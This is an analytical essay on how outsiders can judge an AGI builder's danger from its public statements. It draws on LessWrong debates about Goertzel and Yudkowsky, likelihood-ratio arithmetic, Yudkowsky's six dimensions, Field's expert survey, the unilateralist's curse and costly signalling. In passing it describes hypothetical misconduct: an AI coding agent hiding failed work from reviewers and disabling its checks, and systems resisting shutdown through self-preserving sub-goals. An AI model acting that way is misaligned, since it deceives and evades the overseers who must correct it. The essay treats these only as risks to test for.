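# Judging an AI project's safety by what its builders say

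## What it means to call an AI researcher dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some researchers who expect AGI also think it could do enormous damage, up to killing everyone. Governments, donors, job applicants and rival researchers therefore have to decide which projects to worry about. They can seldom examine the system itself, which may not exist yet, but they can read what its builder says. A builder is whoever makes an AI system, from one researcher to a large company. A builder's stated views are what it says in public about risk, goals and safety plans, including any pledges.

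In the 2000s, AI builders often stated their views in mailing-list posts and essays. Large companies now also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. They release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests and known risks. A safety case is a more demanding document that gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The builder usually writes all of these, though an outside evaluator may test the models or review the claims. Much of this writing concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its builders intend.

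### The 2010 exchange about Ben Goertzel

In early 2010 Ben Goertzel was building an AGI while serving as Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit devoted to the danger that AGI might destroy humanity. That January, in *Advice for AI makers*, Armstrong (2010) asked readers of the forum LessWrong how someone set on building an AI might do it more safely. Wei Dai commented that he had always wondered why the Institute hired Goertzel. He had just read Goertzel's account of Webmind, a start-up that tried to build an AGI during the dot-com bubble and ran out of money. Goertzel had also recently been helping his friend Hugo de Garis build an AI at Xiamen University on a Chinese government grant. Wei Dai asked how the Institute could persuade anyone to give up building an AGI when its own research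 director was helping to build one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, replied that he and Goertzel were "both convinced the other is mostly harmless". (This is only Yudkowsky's report of Goertzel's view.) A commenter named wedrifid asked how much of the harmlessness was "perceived impotence" and how much was "an approximately sane way of thinking". Yudkowsky answered, "Wholly perceived impotence." He thought Goertzel was harmless because he expected Goertzel to fail, and gave him no credit for his views on risk.

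Wei Dai also brought up an old post in which he had quoted Yudkowsky in January 2005 on Novamente, the name of both Goertzel's company and the AGI design it was developing: "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". Yudkowsky had added that he would otherwise be working for Goertzel. Wei Dai wanted to know how the two men had since come to share an institute. Nobody there would tell him, so he guessed that there had been a secret compromise after a power struggle.

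The two remarks are consistent even without a change of view, though there may have been one. The 2005 remark is about what would happen if Novamente worked, and the 2010 remark is about whether it will work. A person can believe that a project would kill everyone if it succeeded and also that it will almost certainly fail.

Another commenter asked wedrifid whether he believed Yudkowsky's answer. Wedrifid said he didn't know enough about Goertzel's abilities to judge, and added that being unable to think sanely about risk "may have little bearing on your capabilities with respect to AGI research". On this view, an outsider can't infer from someone's foolish writing about safety that they are unable to build a working system.

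Goertzel's job title at the Singularity Institute was weak evidence that the Institute approved his safety plans or that he shared its fears. The Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, describes him as responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division. But Goertzel (2010) describes a much smaller role in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, written that October. He says he took the title while the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that it and Novamente had started in 2008. He says he never directed any other research there, and gave up the title some time after the Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus.

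In the same post, Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he rejected his critics' claim that building it without a proof of safety would probably do so. If asked only whether AGI is dangerous, both he and Yudkowsky would have said yes.

### Three parts of danger

People in the 2010 thread used "harmless" to mean several different things. A builder's danger has three parts: the chance that its work yields a powerful system, the chance of harm if it does, and the builder's effect on what other people build, through its ideas, its funding and the competition it creates. Yudkowsky's phrase "perceived impotence" meant that he thought a powerful system was unlikely. In 2005 he had said that harm was almost certain if such a system were built.

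The chance of a powerful system and the chance of harm given one multiply together. The figures below are invented.

| Builder | Chance of a powerful system | Chance of harm if so | Chance of causing harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless amateur | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Careful leading lab | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Careless leading lab | 30% | 50% | 15% |

In the table, the careful lab is three times as dangerous as the careless amateur, although judging by attitude alone would reverse that ranking. For the lab to become the safer of the two at its present ability, its chance of harm would have to fall below about 1.7%. Making the careless lab careful reduces its danger by 13.5 percentage points, while reforming the amateur could reduce the danger by half a point at most. Outsiders therefore have the most reason to judge a builder's attitude accurately when the builder is likely to succeed.

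Evidence about ability mostly has nothing to do with safety. In Goertzel's case, it included the size of his team at Novamente, which *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) describes as including 15 programmers and scientists, plus two people in sales and marketing. The CV also lists two cognitive architectures and software for controlling virtual pets in games. Money was short, and Goertzel (2004) complained in *Artificial General Intelligence Research* that paying for AGI work out of consulting revenue was proving "massively" too slow. These facts are more useful than Goertzel's opinions about risk for guessing whether Novamente would succeed.

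More generally, Yudkowsky expected failure because AGI is very hard. In the thread under Armstrong's post, he wrote that this difficulty was why the "hordes of would-be meddling dabblers" hadn't already killed everybody. Armstrong reported that the AI maker he was trying to advise had offered the same excuse, saying that he wouldn't make much difference to the subject and so wouldn't generate much risk.

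The excuse that a project is too unlikely to succeed to be dangerous may well be true when a builder makes it, but it can quickly stop being true. Suppose the chance of harm given success is close to 100%. Then the danger roughly equals the chance of success, and if new money or a new idea multiplies that chance by ten, the danger also rises tenfold, even if the builder's opinions haven't changed. Wei Dai was getting at this when he asked whether Yudkowsky had changed his estimate now that Goertzel had persuaded the Chinese government to fund AGI. Yudkowsky answered that de Garis was "around two orders of magnitude more harmless than Ben", which didn't address how the funding would affect Goertzel's chances. Judgements that a builder is unlikely to succeed need to be rechecked as resources change, and how often outsiders get them right is an empirical question.

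The chance of harm if a project succeeds depends on what the builder puts into the system and how the system then behaves. Goertzel's plan, described in the early draft *Novamente goal system*, included a goal named MaximizeFriendliness, which he considered very close to the "Friendliness" that Yudkowsky wanted at the top of an AI's goals. Someone comparing the two men's stated aims would have found little difference.

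They were much further apart on what would count as achieving the aim. In the same month as the finish-line remark, Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, asked for a model of the AI accurate enough to put essentially all of its probability on friendly outcomes. ("FAI" is friendly AI.) He divided the work into four problems:

- find a class of properties that one can prove a self-improving system will keep
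- design a system that proves it keeps such a property
- find a method, itself open to checking, for turning a human intention into such a property
- "Intend something good."

A sincere statement of good intentions is evidence about the last of these but not the other three. This is a problem even for readers who reject Yudkowsky's demand for proof, because if safety takes technical work, people who mean well can still build something unsafe. Their stated views can still help if they include a plan detailed enough for others to find its mistakes.

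Effects on other people are the hardest part to quantify. Wei Dai asked about the people Goertzel might help to get funding, partly through his position at the Institute, and about the message the public would get if the Institute seemed not to take the risk seriously. Yudkowsky thought the reverse far more likely, which wedrifid took to mean that the position might reduce the money Goertzel raised for other risky builders. Neither of them offered evidence. Goertzel could influence the field even if Novamente failed. OpenCog was open source, so others could build on it, and *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) introduces him as the founder of a conference series on AGI.

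These effects can be as large as the direct ones. Suppose the careful lab in the table publishes a technique that raises a careless rival's chance of building a powerful system by two percentage points, and that the rival's system would have a 50% chance of doing harm. That adds one percentage point to the lab's 1.5%. The lab can also reduce the risk by hiring people who would otherwise have worked for the rival, or by showing the rival a cheap way to make its system safer. A lab that closes out of caution doesn't eliminate its 1.5% if a careless competitor takes over its staff and customers.

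A builder's stated views are mainly evidence of how likely its project is to cause harm if it succeeds. They give some indication of whether the builder would run tests, delay a release or abandon a design that looked bad, but very little of whether it could build the system at all. However, some people who think AGI is dangerous decline to work on it, which makes them less likely to produce a powerful system. Goertzel noted that the Institute's own research group was doing no practical AGI work for this reason. A builder that talks about safety can also gain a reputation for taking it seriously, which can attract money and staff and so make the builder more capable.

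### How much a statement about safety should change one's mind

Here, a builder is careful if it would take the steps that make harm unlikely, such as testing a system properly and holding it back when the tests go badly. Outsiders can't observe this directly, so they have to ask how often careful and careless builders would each produce the available evidence. The likelihood ratio is the frequency for careful builders divided by the frequency for careless ones.

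Suppose 95% of careful builders and 85% of careless ones say they take safety seriously. (These numbers are invented too.) The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12. Suppose also that an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain builder is careful. Out of 1,000 such builders, 300 would be careful and 285 of those would make the statement, while 700 would be careless and 595 of those would make it. Careful builders would make 285 of the 880 statements, so hearing the statement raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 32%.

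This barely changes the estimated danger. If the builder is a leading lab with the chances in the table above, and the outsider is unsure whether it is the careful or the careless one, the estimated chance of harm falls from about 11% to 10.6%.

Silence about safety would be more informative than talk about it. Only 15 of the 300 careful builders say nothing about safety, compared with 105 of the 700 careless ones, so a builder who stays silent has a 12.5% chance of being careful. An outsider could reasonably be alarmed by a lab that never mentions safety, even if hardly reassured by one that does.

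Repetition doesn't help much either. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 57%. But ten speeches by the same chief executive aren't independent, since someone willing to say something once without meaning it will usually say it again.

A safety slogan that careful and careless builders adopt equally often has a likelihood ratio of one, so it is no evidence of which kind of builder is using it. In the thread under Armstrong's post, a commenter named satt used the term for a different question, whether people who survive a year without an AI catastrophe can learn anything from it about why they survived. Satt argued that if they would see a quiet year under either explanation, the observation has "a likelihood ratio of one" and is no evidence for either.

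The ratio depends on what the builder says, and some statements are much stronger evidence than others. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute and showed a draft to its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had failed to answer clearly in writing, and that he was working on both problems. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky counted this reply significantly in the Institute's favour, because it made him think the Institute was more likely to address the problems. His inference seems right to me, at least if organisations that don't intend to change seldom concede so much.

 

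If 60% of the organisations that mean to fix their problems would make such an admission, and 20% of those that don't would, then an organisation that means to fix its problems is three times as likely to make it. Someone who saw a 30% chance that an organisation meant to fix its problems would raise that to about 56% after the admission.

A builder can be sincere about safety without being careful. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that by 2001 he had already noticed the problem of making AI friendly but still didn't say "Stop". He attributes this to not having grasped, on a gut level, that nature was allowed to kill him. An outsider who questioned him then would have heard real concern, though by his own later account he had not drawn the obvious conclusion from it. Checking for lies would not have revealed this, and builders like him raise the share of careless builders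 who say the right things.

### Four views

Disagreements about how to judge builders are mostly about how large these ratios are and whether better evidence is available. One view is that a builder's stated beliefs are real evidence, because people who have thought hard about a danger talk and plan differently from people who haven't. Another is that builders can make such statements just as easily whether they are true or false, so only conduct under incentives counts, especially acts that demand more sacrifice than a careless builder would accept. A third is that safety depends on the design, so an unsafe design is equally unsafe whether its builder is thoughtful or reckless. The last is that outsiders should inspect every builder alike, because they are too poor at telling careful builders from careless ones to exempt anyone with a good reputation.

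## The view that a builder's stated beliefs are real evidence

Precautions require time and money, and people rarely take them against something they think can't happen. If a builder believes that anyone can switch off an AI that misbehaves, the builder has no reason to test whether its own system would resist shutdown. An outsider who hears the builder say this can infer that it will probably skip that test.

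This argument is much stronger when builders deny a danger than when they express concern about it. A builder who sees a danger may still do nothing about it, but one who doesn't see it will guard against it only by accident, for instance because a customer demands tests that happen to catch the same fault.

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that Google's co-founder Larry Page rightly opposed mistreating sentient beings for being made of silicon, but expected AGI to be friendly automatically. Yudkowsky thought Page was therefore liable to object to alignment work as an attempt to keep AI "chained up". This is a critic's account of Page's views. If it is accurate, a project under Page's control could have lost its safety work because of a sincere and well-meant belief.

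A builder's denial that AGI is dangerous counts against them only if the danger is real. A builder who correctly concludes that AGI will be safe loses nothing by skipping the precautions. Outsiders who treat denial as a warning sign have therefore already made a judgment about how large the risk is.

### Detailed and generic statements

Almost any company could say "we take safety seriously". Suppose a company building an AI agent to write software publishes something more specific. It says the agent may learn to hide failed work from reviewers, and that staff will plant known failures to see how often it does. If the agent hides more than one in a hundred of these, people will go back to reviewing everything by hand. If it ever disables the checks, the company will stop training.

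Somebody had to think about how that particular system could fail before they could write this. The company has also told outsiders which result would change its plan and which would end the work, so they can later ask what the results were. (Whether builders keep such promises is a separate question.)

A careless company could imitate the statement, but it would need to employ someone who understands the failure, and that person might make the company more careful. Copying another company's plan would be easier, but the plan wouldn't contain answers to questions about the company's own system.

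Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of careful builders and 5% of careless ones publish a plan this specific. The likelihood ratio is 8, so an outsider who started with a 30% chance that a builder was careful would move to about 77%. The generic statement in the earlier example moved the same outsider only to 32%. A missing plan would lower the estimate to about 21%. That is much weaker evidence of carelessness than complete silence about safety, because in this example most careful builders don't publish a plan either.

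Rob Bensinger of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) argued for publishing plans in *A challenge for AGI organizations* (2022). He was writing up a point that Yudkowsky wanted to make, with support from their colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan, which Bensinger summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they praised the company for stating it. Bensinger argued that writing a plan makes people put their crucial assumptions in one place, where readers can spot inconsistencies and staff can notice when new information has overturned an assumption. The plan can branch wherever the builder doesn't yet know the answer to an important question. His example of a plan too vague to be useful was to build AGI and trust that everyone would be "particularly conscientious about safety" once it existed.

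People can easily read too much into a missing plan. Rob Bensinger reported Yudkowsky's impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no alignment plan, even a secret one. MIRI hadn't shown either company a draft. One commenter replied that they would be very surprised if the companies had done very little strategic thinking, and less surprised if the staff hadn't reached a consensus or written it down. Bensinger also accepted that a company might keep parts of its plan vague to avoid revealing how to build more capable AI. A very careful company could do that, but it would have less excuse for being vague about whether anything could go wrong.

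### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions* in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI published it almost unedited in May 2022, after repeatedly failing to produce a rewrite it liked. For each of six qualities, he describes what a project would do at the "token", "improving" and "adequate" levels, and for some he adds an "excellent" level. The table gives his adequate level and a judgement of how much an outsider could learn from the builder's words alone.

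| Dimension | What counts as adequate | What words can tell an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | A lot about what leaders believe, little about who would win a dispute |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep dangerous ideas secret, and staff see only what they need | The official policy |
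| Operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort | Almost nothing |
| Common good commitment | Leaders and staff have an explicit long-run goal for humanity's benefit, and put first not destroying humanity themselves | Whether a commitment exists, but not whether it is credible |
| Alignment mindset | Someone who can invent new and deep safety measures leads the technical work, with the power to insist on them | A good deal, if the reader is an expert |
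| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else | Little, and nothing about safety |

Trustworthy command means that the people with legal and practical control of the system won't undo the safety work. Leaders' public statements can show that a project lacks it. In 2017, Yudkowsky worried that Elon Musk, who sat on OpenAI's board until February 2018, had apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI. If Musk could sway a majority of the board, OpenAI failed even the token level. Reassuring statements are less useful because they don't show what happens when the board and the engineers disagree. At the adequate level, the board accepts that the technical leaders are ready to erase the disks if the board suddenly decides to release the AI.

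Research closure is harder to judge from outside, because a company's habits can be very different from its policy. In Yudkowsky's token version, researchers may in principle keep a dangerous discovery to themselves, but a colleague always points out that someone else will publish it in six months, and a researcher who stays quiet is moderately worse off for it. An outsider would need to talk to the staff to find this out. Closure also makes it harder to judge builders by what they say, since a project that keeps secrets well gives outsiders less to read.

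Security measures range from keeping strangers out of the building to keeping the AI in a guarded server room with no connection to the outside. A company's statements are almost useless for judging its security, because any company can claim to have good security, and one that described its defences in enough detail to convince an expert might be helping a thief.

For common good commitment, Yudkowsky mocked the token level as "vague handwavy things" about democracy and apple pie. The adequate level includes a long-run goal such as coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. It also requires moral humility that affects policy. He thought a builder could do well on this dimension relatively easily, but not just by publishing a mission statement about moral humility.

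A builder's words are most useful for judging alignment mindset. At the adequate level, the project has clearly written down the assumptions that its safety depends on, and it monitors whether they are true. Yudkowsky used this test on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thought Christiano's scheme for safe AGI was orders of magnitude too expensive and had circular dependencies. But other people could break down and examine the scheme's assumptions, so Yudkowsky wouldn't totally rule out a project with Christiano in technical command.

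To judge a builder's stated beliefs, the reader has to be good at alignment too. Yudkowsky writes that "happy innocents cannot distinguish useful paranoia from suits making empty statements". His answer was that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, which doesn't help an outsider who can't tell whether those two are right.

Resources matter because a careful project needs time to make its system safe before a careless one catches up. They are evidence of a project's ability, and outsiders can estimate them from its budget, staff and computing power.

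In 2017 Yudkowsky thought neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had risen above the lowest level on alignment mindset. Commenting in 2022, Bensinger said no existing AGI project was close to adequate on all six dimensions. If every builder falls short of adequate, that standard can't help an outsider choose between them. The lower levels can, and there a builder's words still help somewhat to distinguish a company that has hired people to work on alignment from one that has hired only ethicists.

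### Disagreement or unfamiliarity

Builders who dismiss the danger may have weighed the arguments or may never have come across them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out which is more common among AI experts. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

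Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two of the safety concepts were "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to share sub-goals such as self-preservation, and "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

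Among respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Just 21% said they knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

The table shows answers to five of the statements. The correlations are between agreement with each statement and familiarity with instrumental convergence. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect negative one, with agreement falling as familiarity rises.

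| Statement | Agree | Correlation with familiarity | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 0.09 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | −0.23 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | −0.14 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
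| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | −0.19 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | −0.30 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The most general statement of concern was the least useful for telling informed respondents from uninformed ones, because most people endorsed it and familiarity made almost no difference. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. The statement that we can always turn an AI off separated informed from uninformed respondents much better. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well or better, 15% agreed with it, compared with 41% of the rest. An outsider who can ask a builder only one question would probably learn more from "Could you always turn it off?" than from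 "Are you concerned?"

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data support this only modestly. Even the strongest correlation in the table, −0.30, would account for just 9% of the variation in people's answers. It is also unclear whether reading about safety makes people worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The handful of safety researchers, who were unusually worried and unusually well read, may explain part of the pattern.

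Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of them clearly changed people's minds. This counts against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, though a passage that takes under five minutes to read is unlikely to make up for years of unfamiliarity.

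Some people who disagree have certainly considered the arguments. One respondent objected that the reading extrapolated from a trend in a way that would eventually predict transistors too small to be physically possible. Whether or not that objection is right, it responds to the argument. Goertzel rejected his critics' case after holding a title at their institute, so his view can't be attributed to ignorance of their case.

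An outsider can check whether a builder understands the argument it rejects by asking the builder to explain it. If the builder can't, it may change course on hearing the argument. Otherwise it probably won't, but its objections are worth reading because they may show that the risk is smaller than the outsider thought.

### Builders who are wrong about themselves

Yudkowsky's early career is a difficult case for anyone inclined to trust a thoughtful builder. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that he had claimed to take into account the risk of a fundamental mistake, and had argued for accepting that risk. In late 2002, he concluded that the risk he had wanted to tolerate with the AI he proposed in 1997 would have killed him. He says he had carefully avoided updating his plans for six years.

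He thinks the reasons were partly social. People working on AGI respected those who had written code, or who were at least ready to start once they had funding. Anyone who said "I'm not ready" lost status. He may also have disliked the idea of slowing progress towards the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, which he considered necessary and good. If he hadn't noticed these motives himself, an outsider couldn't have found them in his public statements.

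It might have helped to ask him what would make him stop, though that is easy to say in hindsight. By his own account, he had plenty of arguments for going ahead in ignorance, and only later saw that the safe rule was to wait until he positively knew it was safe. He never had the code to run, so nobody knows whether he would have lost his nerve at the end. He rejects that excuse because he had fully intended to build the AI and run it.

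MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) describes a related mistake. It is a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Coral splits the mindset needed to design secure software into an easier part and a harder part. The easier part, which MIRI calls "ordinary paranoia", begins with the ability to imagine adversaries. Many programmers can do this, but Coral warns that they may overestimate how safe they are because they have overlooked the harder part. A builder in this position could write a long list of possible attacks and sincerely believe it was complete, and outsiders who judge such lists by their length would rate it highly.

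Yudkowsky could be making the same kind of mistake when he judges other people's projects. In 2008, a commenter named Cormac asked him how much his "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at every stage of his career. Its author later wrote that a second version should either drop the overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. The evidence still seems a good reason to use the six dimensions as a list of questions and give less weight to his verdicts on particular companies.

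### Why builders tend to be optimists

In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't. Austin may well have been sincere, but of all the people who could have done it, the one who did was likely to be someone who thought the risk was small.

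In their model, several people could each take some action alone, and each wants to do so only if it is good for the world. Each person estimates the action's true value, V, with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly acts is p = 1 − F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If N people make independent errors, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

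Suppose the action is building an AGI, its true value is −1, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 16%. The last column below gives the average estimate of whichever potential builder is most optimistic.

| Potential builders | Chance that someone builds | Average highest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |

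Nobody in this model is selfish, dishonest or biased, and the average potential builder correctly thinks that building would be a mistake. But with ten potential builders, somebody will probably build anyway, sincerely believing that it is good for the world.

This is a serious problem for using stated beliefs as evidence. Every builder in the model could truthfully say, "We weighed the risks and decided that building was worth it," because anyone who couldn't has already dropped out. So the statement has a likelihood ratio of one, even if outsiders could be certain that the speaker meant it.

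What a builder says about its own optimism could be more useful. Bostrom and colleagues show that people who understand the problem should demand a higher estimate before they act. If values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and values average zero, the best threshold is 0.54 with two potential builders and 1 with four. Raising it from zero to 1 cuts the chance that one of four people takes an action worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. Outsiders can therefore ask a builder how it has allowed for other capable people having looked at the same project and declined.

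The figures depend on the errors being independent. If all ten potential builders had read the same mistaken argument and made the same error, the chance that someone went ahead would still be 16%. Real AI researchers read each other's papers and move between companies, so the real chance is probably somewhere between that and the figure for independent errors. A lone optimist isn't necessarily wrong, either. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought about progress that most of their contemporaries opposed.

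A builder can reply that it knows more than the people who stayed out. In the model, everyone's errors are the same size, which is unfair to someone who has spent years running these systems. Halving the errors cuts the chance of a mistaken launch by one of five builders from 58% to 11%, so if builders are that much better informed, selection isn't much of a worry.

Whether a builder's stated beliefs are real evidence depends on the kind of knowledge the builder has. Field's respondents were mostly experts in machine learning, and most knew little about instrumental convergence, so someone can know a great deal about how an AI works without having studied how it might become dangerous. People with the relevant knowledge may also have left. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't undertake a project because they thought it was a bad idea and stopped developing the ability to do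 it.

Selection also affects outsiders, because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, just as people who don't are more likely to build AI. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, while industry respondents averaged 3.57. Neither group is neutral, and the gap would be much the same if both were entirely sincere.

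Some builders go ahead even though they think AGI is very dangerous, because they want to get there before someone careless does. The curse assumes that the value of building doesn't depend on who builds, and these builders say it does. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, made a version of this argument in 2008 in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought Yudkowsky's plan to solve safety before building anything would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first and his work was unlikely to affect the future. Legg also expected that someone working on safety without a concrete design would miss important things.

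The argument can work, but it depends heavily on the builder's estimate of its own system's risk. Suppose a careless rival is certain to build an AGI with a 50% chance of causing harm unless a careful lab builds one first and stops it. If the lab's own system has a 5% chance of causing harm, the lab reduces the total risk as long as it has more than about a 5% chance of stopping the rival. If its system actually has a 40% chance of causing harm, the lab needs more than a 67% chance of stopping the rival to reduce the total risk. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that the lab's entry makes other developers hurry.

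Yudkowsky thought this had already happened by 2017. He wrote that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had been trying to build up a safe lead before Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race". This creates another selection effect, because the people who join a race out of worry will tend to be those with the lowest opinion of their rivals and the highest opinion of themselves. Carl Shulman, another commenter in the 2008 thread, said the argument for cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival wasn't wrong in itself, but went wrong when people used it "in a biased fashion".

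Bostrom and colleagues describe a physicist who may have been in this position. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively. Someone who questioned him at the start of the war could have confirmed that he feared the bomb, but would have needed separate evidence about the German programme to judge whether he should help build one.

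## The view that only conduct under incentives counts

A builder that seems careful finds it easier to hire researchers who worry about safety, reassure regulators and sell to cautious customers. A careless builder wants these advantages as much as a careful one does, so it has the same reason to make reassuring statements. People who hold this view therefore give a builder's statements little or no weight and look at what it does when caution puts it at a disadvantage.

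### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without losing anything, whether it is true or false. If careful and careless builders gain equally from sounding careful, both will sound careful, so their words are not evidence of which kind they are (the likelihood ratio is one).

Cheap talk, meaning statements that bring the speaker no direct penalty or reward, can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how informative it can be when someone with private knowledge sends a message to someone who then makes a decision.

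Suppose a lab knows how safe its system is on a scale from 0 to 1, and every score is equally likely. A regulator wants to permit an amount of deployment equal to the score, while the lab always wants 0.1 more than that. If the regulator believed exact figures, the lab would inflate them. But the lab can still truthfully report whether its score is above or below 0.3. The regulator permits 0.15 on hearing "below" and 0.65 on hearing "above", the average score in each range. A lab with a score of 0.2 would like to deploy 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below". If the lab wanted 0.25 more than the regulator, no message would be informative.

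Builders and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, so builders' statements about safety may be informative even when making them requires no sacrifice. The statements are less informative the more a builder stands to gain from taking risks that the public wouldn't accept.

A costly signal is an act that a careless builder would find too expensive to imitate. The idea comes from Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on job markets. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find studying easier, so a degree can identify them even if it teaches them nothing useful. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes a definition in which Spence described a seller's activity whose cost "varies with product quality". An act that costs every builder the same can't distinguish careful builders from careless ones in this way, however expensive it is.

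For example, a builder could let outside testers block its next release. Suppose this would cost a careful builder $60 million on average and a careless one $150 million, because the testers would find more problems in the careless builder's system. If a reputation for care is worth $100 million, only the careful builder will agree to the tests, but if it is worth $200 million, both will.

Real builders differ in money and circumstances, so their choices would separate the careful from the careless less cleanly. Suppose 40% of careful builders and 5% of careless ones accept the testers. Those are the same shares as for the detailed safety plan in the earlier example, so seeing a builder accept would also raise an outsider's estimate that the builder is careful from 30% to about 77%. Most careless builders lack the understanding to write a detailed plan, whereas they refuse the testers because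 they expect to lose money by accepting.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies this idea to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They borrowed four kinds of signal from research on how states convince each other that they mean what they say. Quek had derived the four by asking when the sender bears the burden of a signal and whether that burden depends on what the sender does later.

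| Kind of signal | When the builder pays | What the cost depends on | An AI example from CSET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | The builder pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test its models |
| Sunk costs | Now | Nothing, because the money is gone either way | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | Nothing, as long as the builder keeps paying | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for chip use in data centres |
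| Reducible costs | Now | The builder can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

People who hold this view distrust statements, but they can still count a public promise as evidence. A builder that expects to break the promise also expects to be punished for it, so making the promise is riskier for a careless builder than for a careful one. This only works if customers, staff or courts will actually punish a broken promise.

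Installment costs have a similar weakness, because a builder can announce ten years of safety spending and stop after one. Quek points out that the sender may also need to tie its hands, for instance by signing a contract that makes stopping expensive.

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. For tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, only a high cost made a signal more credible than one with no cost. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. If this carries over from international politics to AI companies, outsiders will mostly ignore small sacrifices. But the experiments measured whether people find signals credible, not whether they are right to.

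### Claude, ChatGPT and the dispute with Sam Altman

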